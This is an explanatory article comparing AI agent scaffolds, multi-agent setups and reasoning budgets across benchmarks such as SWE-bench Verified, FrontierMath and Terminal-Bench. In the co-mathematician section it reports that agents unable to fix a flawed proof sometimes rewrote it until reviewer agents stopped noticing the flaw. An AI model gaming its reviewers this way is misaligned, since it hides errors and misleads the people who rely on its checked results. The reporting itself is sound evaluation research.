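Instead of making more attempts, a model can spend more tokens on one. On the leaderboard that Land reproduces, GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its High setting, for $1.39 per puzzle, and 52.9% at X-High, for $1.90. Those 9.6 points cost an extra 51 cents per puzzle, while the 20 points from Land's system cost an extra $37. Longer reasoning was far cheaper per point, but X-High was the model's highest setting.

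*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple theoretical model to compare voting across several attempts with longer reasoning. In the model, all attempts at a task share the same outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If each attempt fails with probability ε below one half, the failure rate of a vote falls towards ρε as the number of attempts grows. Longer reasoning also reaches a limit, because some errors remain however long the AI system thinks.

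In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers, a reasoning budget of b gives a failure rate of 0.08 + 0.22e^(−b). A single attempt with b = 1 fails about 16% of the time, and more reasoning can't reduce this below 8%. Voting can therefore reach a lower failure rate only if ρ is below about 0.5. The example shows why the choice between voting and more reasoning depends on how often a model repeats its own mistakes.

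### Dividing the work in the AI co-mathematician

Several copies of a model can also work on different parts of a task. In Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent sets up separate lines of work, each with its own coordinator. These coordinators can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Reviewer agents check each report, and the system can't mark it as finished until they all approve.

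Epoch AI tested the system on the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. According to *AI co-mathematician*, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19%. It solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved.

The 29-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the two systems also had different tools and compute limits. Gemini's score came from Epoch AI's standard scaffold, which had a Python interpreter and a fixed token limit. The AI co-mathematician had its own tools, no limit on tokens or model calls, and up to 48 hours per problem. It could also pass proofs to Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system. To measure the effect of dividing the work, Google DeepMind would have to give a single agent the same tools and similar compute.

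In the developers' own tests, reviewers caught logical errors, and revising the work then led to a correct solution. Review could also make things worse. When an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes kept rewriting it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. At other times, agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning made less sense with each revision.

### Several agents at equal compute

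A group of agents makes more model calls than one agent, so it can score higher just by having more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes counting a group's gain as evidence that cooperation helps only if the agents working alone had at least as much compute. If those agents match the group with no more compute, the comparison rules out a benefit from cooperation.

He applies the rule to an experiment by Choi and colleagues with 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote on five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the agents debated, by reading each other's answers and then answering again, they reached 71.5%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but about 3 points lower than the vote, and it used more compute than the vote.

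Debate can lower accuracy when agents abandon correct answers. Suppose that in each round 20% of wrong agents become right and 10% of right agents become wrong. If 75% start out right, the first round changes accuracy by 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.025, a loss of 2.5 percentage points. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only when fewer than two-thirds of the agents are right at the start.

Reading each other's answers is also expensive. With K agents and T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate uses as many tokens as

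KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 20 attempts. Across nine published studies, groups scored an average of 4.2 points less than repeated sampling or other baselines with a matched budget.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with several kinds of multi-agent group on questions that required combining several facts, giving the single agent and each group the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

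Tran and Kiela argue that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the text its sender has read. In their notation, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where Y is the answer, C is everything the single agent can see, M is a message written from C, and I measures shared information. A perfect reader of C would therefore lose nothing by working alone. Real models can overlook facts in long or confusing text, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up in those cases. The argument also assumes that one agent can take in all the relevant material, which isn't true when the agents must gather it first.

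In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on tasks that require such gathering, using nine models and six benchmarks. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the other two, the agents discussed their work with each other, with a coordinator in one and without a coordinator in the other. The table gives average success rates, and figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

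| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Best of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | About 21% | About 32% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
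| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Finance Agent gained most because its tasks split easily into separate parts. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, which used up tokens without helping.

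Nothing picked the best output from the separate agents, so their poor results don't show that repeated attempts are useless. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks for each combination of model and group, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

The compute was probably unequal too. Kim and colleagues report matching reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, but the groups took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. The most complex kind of group solved nearly as many tasks overall as one agent (45.2% against 46.6%) but had a fifth as many successes per token, so it must have used far more tokens in total. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the losses on PlanCraft are still convincing, because the groups did worse with more compute. The 28-point gain on Finance Agent may come partly from the extra compute.

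Kim and colleagues suggest using one agent when it already solves more than about 45% of tasks. Their averages fit this rule only loosely. A single agent scored well above the threshold on Workbench, yet the best group of agents still gained 3.5 points. Adding a coordinator lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent was below the threshold. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to matter more than how well one agent already does.

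Adding agents also increases the work of coordinating them. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts 7 turns for one agent, about 69 for six and about 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when groups of agents built web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the groups grew.

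## How much does the choice of scaffold change a model's score?

A scaffold that fits the model or the task badly can lower a score by tens of percentage points, but switching between two well-built scaffolds usually changes it by only a few. This can explain why some published comparisons report gaps of more than 30 points between scaffolds, while others find differences no larger than those between two identical runs. Because the scaffold supplies the model's prompts, tools and extra attempts, two scaffolds can give one model similar tools and still produce different scores.

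### How a scaffold helps or gets in the way

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into building the model's context, carrying out its actions and deciding when to stop. A fault in any of these can make a capable model fail.

Context management, which determines what the model sees at each step, matters most when the context window is small. In an experiment by Sydney Lewis that Liu and Han cite, better context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of 20,000 tokens. It helps less with larger windows. Mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's window on 11 hard tasks, and the two scaffolds that shorten the history solved only three of those tasks between them.

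Loop control determines when the model gets another turn. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, limits each response to 32,000 tokens and does not prompt the model to continue after a response reaches that limit. In one set of 447 tasks, Liu and Han found that 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hit its own limit in 52 attempts on the same tasks, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the limit.

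A scaffold can also do so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which an agent has to download many pages of trade records, retry failed requests and remove duplicates. The original scaffold did all of this. A Kimi model and a Claude model both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these steps to the model and compared its records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama 3.3 70B. The new scoring alone had not separated the models, because the original scaffold submitted identical records for all of them.

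The form of the tools and their output affects whether a model's correct idea becomes a correct result. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 software repair tasks, using the same model, GLM 5.1, with two different adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text format that gives the position and surroundings of every changed line. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch, which cut these failures to below 1.5%.

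Averaged over three runs, the pass rate was 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Liu and Han cite 19.1% and 73.4% for the same comparison. Under the minimal adapter, 30.9% of patches applied, and about 62% of those solved the problem (19.3 / 30.9), so most of the gap comes from the format and very little from the quality of the repairs.

A strong model can often work around a missing tool. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, so Claude Opus 5 had to edit files through the command line. It solved 36 and 37 of 45 hard tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 in three runs with every tool. Without the command line, it couldn't run code but still solved 34.

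The checks a scaffold makes before stopping determine what happens to an unfinished or wrong solution. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the response limit, 32 had changed no code, which a simple check could have detected. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) classified the failures of three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions in six attempts with one model and eight with another, even though it includes explicit verification steps. Goose and OpenCode had no failures of this type. Goose more often gave up when stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns were similar with both models, so they probably come from the scaffolds. An agent that reports failure may be more useful than one that submits a wrong repair, although a pass rate counts both as failures.

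### Comparisons with large gaps

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran several models on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, using both SWE-agent and HAL's general-purpose scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, also a gap of 34 points, and o4-mini's gap was nearly 48 points.

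*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports a similar gap on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. HAL's developers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%.

HAL's developers later accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and dropped one impossible task, which raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. Those 17 points came from better grading, not from the scaffold. The 42% score used the old grading, so the fair comparison is with 78%.

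Other models gained less from the same switch, and one lost.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |

*Claw-SWE-Bench* also compares seven scaffolds after connecting each with a full adapter. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes Agent solved 62.8% of tasks and GenericAgent 38.5%, a gap of 24.3 points. With each of the other two models, the same two scaffolds were about 10 points apart. Zheng and colleagues ran every combination three times on 350 tasks, so chance can't explain gaps of this size. But most of the spread comes from GenericAgent and a version of it that a program had rewritten using feedback from the test tasks. The other five scaffolds were within 4.4 points of each other with GLM 5.1, 5.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 10.3 with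 Qwen 3.6-flash.

### Comparisons with small gaps

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. In February 2026, METR compared its own ReAct and Triframe scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. METR's ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several others rate the proposals.

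METR recalculated the horizons on random resamples of its tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

The test may understate what the two products can do. People usually check on them as they work, but METR ran them alone, and GPT-5 in Codex often stopped to offer further help when there was no user to reply. METR also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI had trained for coding, which might work better in Codex.

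Vats and Golev ran each of their three scaffolds once with each model on the same 50 tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest difference between scaffolds with the same model was 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. Differences were sometimes larger on particular kinds of task. Only eight tasks involved writing a new program, which gave each scaffold 16 attempts across the two models. OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of them (69%), while Goose and OpenCode each succeeded in 6 (38%).

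Developers also change their scaffolds constantly, so comparing successive versions is another way to measure what a scaffold contributes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same Qwen model. Each release ran twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend across releases (a rank correlation of 0.21 with release order, p = 0.23). The best release, at 39%, was one of the earliest.

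Two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7% of outcomes. If the other 12.3% differed by chance, the average score from two runs on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual scores spanned 16 points, from 23% to 39%, so some releases were probably better than others, but the improvements did not accumulate.

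The releases with the worst results often changed context management or the code that communicates with the model. Every change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced to a decline had passed the project's automatic tests. Those tests check whether the software runs correctly, not how many tasks an agent solves with it.

### Reruns as a control

Most of these comparisons include only one or two runs of each combination of model and scaffold, too few to separate a scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. To measure this variation, they ran seven models in three scaffolds and then reran them with nothing changed. A scaffold has a detectable effect only if switching to it changes the results more than a rerun does.

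The scaffolds were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two have long instructions and specialised tools and automatically shorten the history, while mini-SWE-agent has only a command line. Liu and Han divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 tasks that its developers had rated as taking more than an hour and 447 easier ones (445 could be scored). All attempts ran offline so the agents could not look up published fixes.

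The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved, with reruns separated by commas.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
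| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each of the three scaffolds was best on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for best on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scaffolds' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other. A single run can be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 points, but all three scaffolds solved 24 tasks in the second.

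Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. On the hard tasks, rerunning changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. Total scores change less because most of these changes cancel out.

A scaffold that is reliably better at certain tasks should do better on the same ones in a rerun. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. On 12 tasks, only one scaffold in a pair succeeded in each of the two runs. It was the same scaffold both times on five tasks and a different one on seven, which is about what chance would give. Switching scaffolds also didn't change much about how the models approached the problems. The sets of files a model edited in two attempts at the same task were about as similar when the scaffold changed as when it stayed the same.

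Four of the models also ran on the easier tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's scores cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

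Testing three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models gives twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points. Mini-SWE-agent's only tool is a command line, yet its average score over the four models differed from Claude Code's by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

There were two clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points less than the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points more than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. A developer who had tested only Qwen3.8-27B would have drawn the opposite conclusion about OpenCode from one who had tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Luck may have exaggerated the 14-point lead, since it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks. On the easier tasks, the same two scaffolds were less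 than 2 points apart with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

OpenCode's limit on response length is a likely cause of its poor result with Qwen3.8-27B, but follow-up tests did not prove it. Liu and Han chose 73 tasks on which an attempt had ended at the limit, then ran each task twice with a lower limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 of 146 runs with the lower limit to 99 of 146 with the higher one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

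In another test, Liu and Han took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, mostly by hitting the limit, and added the instruction that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. The modified scaffold solved 63.4% of attempts, but the unmodified scaffold solved 58.5% when they ran it again. Tasks chosen because they failed once include many that failed by bad luck, so without a control, any change will seem to fix some of them.

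The comparison mainly covers one kind of work. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each scaffold on spreadsheet editing and data analysis. The spreadsheet results rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. In data analysis, Claude Code scored highest in the first run and lowest in the second.

### What 45 tasks can detect

The same data show how large a difference must be before a test can detect it. Suppose two scaffolds attempt the same n tasks. Scaffold A solves b tasks that B fails, and B solves c tasks that A fails. Then:

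- difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n
- share of outcomes that changed = (b + c) / n

Tasks that both scaffolds solve, or both fail, don't help show which is better. If the scaffolds are equally good, each of the b + c tasks that only one scaffold solves is equally likely to have been solved by either. McNemar's test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

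In Liu and Han's first round of runs, a switch of scaffold changed about 14% of outcomes. For 45 tasks, that is about six. If all six favour A, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If five favour A and one favours B, p rises to 0.22. A comparison with fewer than six changed outcomes can never reach the threshold, and on 45 tasks this happens often. A true difference of 13 points is therefore detected only about half the time. Even if every changed outcome favoured the better scaffold, the test would detect the difference at most 62% of the time.

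For 445 tasks, about 62 outcomes differ between the two scaffolds. At least 40 of them must favour the same scaffold to reach the threshold, a difference of (40 − 22) / 445, or 4.0 points. Because the split also varies by chance, the true difference has to be about 5 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

By this standard, the 8-point difference that Vats and Golev found on 50 tasks is very weak evidence. The same may be true of Opus 4.1's apparently higher score with CORE-Agent. The CORE-Bench percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, so a lead of almost 10 points would be about four tasks.

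A single run can mislead, even on a large test. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 easier tasks, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent scored 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second run, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Why some gaps are still large

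Chance cannot explain the gaps of 34 and 36 points, which are 17 tasks out of 50 and 16 out of 45. For example, if switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 24 tasks, 20 in favour of one scaffold and 4 in favour of the other, p would be about 0.002. These gaps probably come from scaffolds that suited the model or the task poorly.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points more in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but its time horizon in Claude Code was almost exactly the same as in METR's plain ReAct loop. The tasks differed, which may explain part of this. But if Claude Code were far better than scaffolds in general, it should also have beaten ReAct. More likely, CORE-Agent held Opus 4.5 back, since Opus 4.5 scored 9 points less there than the older Opus 4.1. HAL's developers suggest that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. HAL's general-purpose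 scaffold may also have held models back on software repair, since it was compared with SWE-agent, which was built for that work.

A small omission in setup can also put a scaffold at a disadvantage. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs to search, which fails on a computer with no internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 percentage points lower on the 45 hard tasks. That gap could be due to chance, and Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better on the easier tasks without the program. Still, an evaluator who missed the problem could easily have blamed OpenCode's design.

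HAL's developers also suggest a second explanation for the CORE-Bench gap: Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied much less. Those losses come from a change in the weights, but they show how a developer's training could make its own scaffold look better than it would with other models.

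The evidence that commercial models score higher in their own developer's scaffold is mixed. On the easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds, but the difference was not significant after correction, and on the hard tasks it scored no higher in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own coding scaffold, which was within the range of its results in the three general scaffolds.

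A model can also do better in one scaffold than another for reasons unrelated to such training. METR's early measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR has not optimised either scaffold specifically for one company's models, although it first developed Triframe for o1-preview, an OpenAI model. Liu and Han found that turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but made no clear difference in the other two scaffolds.

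*MedicalHarness* estimates how much pairing matters in a different field. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They divided the variation in scores into parts due to the model (SS_M), the scaffold (SS_H), the fit between the two (SS_MH) and repeated runs (SS_E), and defined the scaffold's share as:

(SS_H + SS_MH) / (SS_M + SS_H + SS_MH + SS_E)

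This came to about a quarter. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced any answer than in how good the answers were, which again suggests that the differences come from loops and stopping rules.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* argues that among leading models, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In one example, six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving to Claude Code. But Liu and Han cite a benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which scores varied by 4.9 points when one model was run in five scaffolds, and by 16.8 points when twelve models were run in one scaffold. Which matters more depends on how similar the models are and how poor the worst scaffold is, so the scaffold will almost always seem to matter more if an evaluator compares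 only models of nearly equal ability.

Liu and Han found that no scaffold leads consistently, but that may also be specific to the three scaffolds they tested. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Hermes Agent scored highest with all three models, beating OpenClaw by 1.9 points each time. A lead that small is hard to detect with one model, but its consistency across all three suggests that some well-built scaffolds have a slight general advantage.

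### Differences in cost

Scaffolds can differ much more in token use than in pass rate. Vats and Golev report that, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000). These counts include tokens used in failed attempts.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's 28,000 tokens per solved task amount to about 13,500 per attempt, or only about 750 for each of an average attempt's 18 turns. Even mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool descriptions take about 800 tokens, and a scaffold also resends the history at every turn. Goose's token count therefore seems to leave out much of the text that Goose resends. Vats and Golev list differences in token counting among the possible causes of the gap.

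Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from its token counts and the developer's prices. On GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much per attempt as OpenCode but did not clearly solve more tasks. On Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

The amount of text that a scaffold resends explains why its cost depends on the model. If the instructions and tool descriptions take P tokens, each step adds g tokens to the history, and an attempt takes n steps, the total input is roughly:

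nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code started with a prompt of P = 16,600 tokens, added g = 1,308 tokens per step and took n = 104 steps, which gives about 8.7 million tokens. For mini-SWE-agent, P = 800, g = 1,037 and n = 141, which gives about 10.3 million. It used more tokens despite the shorter prompt and smaller additions because the model took more steps. These estimates ignore any shortening of the history.

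Token use also rose across the Qwen Code releases, from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine to 668,000 in the latest, although their opening prompts grew by only 8% and the number of turns by 18%. One update, which rewrote the search tools and changed how the model sees their output, raised token use by 52% in a day, while the pass rate stayed at 26%. Failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones, so a scaffold that stopped hopeless attempts early could save a lot of money even if it solved no more tasks.

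A more expensive scaffold sometimes solves more tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent solved 250 of the 350 *Claw-SWE-Bench* tasks for $12, and Hermes Agent solved 286 for $36. GenericAgent cost about 5 cents per solved task, and Hermes Agent cost about 67 cents more for each additional task solved, which is still cheap if a person would otherwise have to do the repair. But ZeroClaw cost $99 with the same model and solved only 266.

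## Do the gains shrink as models get stronger?

Many early scaffolds supplied the planning, checking and error recovery that models lacked. Developers now train these skills into the weights, which Guo and colleagues call internalisation. If this training works, stronger models should need less help from scaffolds. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning have followed this pattern, and they barely help models that already reason before answering.

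The opposing view is that scaffolds matter most on long tasks that only strong models can nearly finish. A weak model fails such a task in any scaffold, but a strong one may fail only because it lost track of an earlier result or stopped before testing its work. Shah and Kathrotia think each view is right for different tasks. They argue that extra structure mainly makes up for gaps in weaker models on short problems, but lets strong models finish long ones they couldn't complete alone. *Mingbird* (2026), which tests small models, also notes that the claim that scaffolds now limit performance is about long tasks and leading models.

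A simple calculation shows how both views could be right. Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and a scaffold catches and repairs half of the mistakes. The chance of finishing the task is qⁿ without the scaffold and ((1 + q)/2)ⁿ with it.

| Chance of getting a step right | One-step task, without and with scaffold | 50-step task, without and with scaffold |
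|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70%, 85% | Both under 0.1% |
| 98% | 98%, 99% | 36.4%, 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9%, 99.95% | 95.1%, 97.5% |

On one-step tasks, the gain shrinks steadily as the model improves. On 50-step tasks, the scaffold adds almost nothing for the weakest model, 24 points for the middle one and 2 points for the strongest. So the gain on a given set of tasks may first grow and then shrink as models improve.

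### Narrower ranges on SWE-bench Verified

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues tabulated published SWE-bench Verified scores for models tested in several scaffolds. Their table leaves out scores from developers' own closed scaffolds.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
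| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 4.4 |

The ranges get much narrower, but the scores come from different sources, which did not always use the same reasoning settings or number of retries. The last row also combines two models, Opus 4 (73.2%) and Opus 4.5 (77.6%). The 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably mixes two versions as well. Its lowest entry has the date of the first version, June 2024, while at least some of the others used an improved version from October. Without that entry, the range is 4.6 points.

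Comparing the same two scaffolds across models is fairer, and the gap between them still shrinks, though by less than the table suggests. SWE-agent with extra tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4, which scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, quotes a larger difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a 2025 forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues. The model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. This indicates how far a weak set-up could understate a 2024 model's ability, but it can't support a trend without a matching pair of scores for a newer model. The lower score is close to the 33.6% in the table, so it may also come from the model's first version.

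The more recent blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) analyzed results from Ramp, a software company that had run coding agents both in their own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. Across 13 models, those with higher scores on an index of general ability tended to lose less when moved to the generic scaffold. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points (from 52.4% to 42.6%) and Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4, while Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

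The trend is weak. It accounts for about 30% of the variation between models (R² = 0.304) and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

### How a score near 100% hides a gain

When a model already solves most of a benchmark, even an excellent scaffold can add only a few percentage points. In Liu and Han's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% of the easier tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code. That 2-point difference may be due to chance, but it amounts to about 30% fewer failures (19 instead of 27). The same proportional cut in failures would raise a score of 50% to about 65%.

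If a scaffold raises the score from s₁ to s₂, the share of failures it removes is:

(s₂ − s₁) / (1 − s₁)

Moving from mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent with extra tools removed 22% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Claude Opus 4. The gain in percentage points fell by nearly half from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the share of failures removed fell by only about a fifth. Much of the apparent decline therefore comes from the stronger models having fewer failures left to fix.

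This measure is also biased. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the tasks solved but removes only 11% of failures, so the measure can make gains for weak models look small. It can also understate gains for strong models if faulty tests make some of the remaining tasks impossible. A ceiling effect doesn't explain Fable 5.2's small loss in Ramp's data, though, because the model solved only about 73% of tasks with either scaffold.

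### Harder tasks at the command line

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, left more room for improvement, and the differences between scaffolds stayed large. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores on the public leaderboard ranged from 33.9% to 49.6%, depending on the scaffold. Scores for two later models varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% in Gemini CLI to 80.2% in TongAgents. Switching from the worst scaffold to the best eliminated 24% of GPT-5's failures and 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

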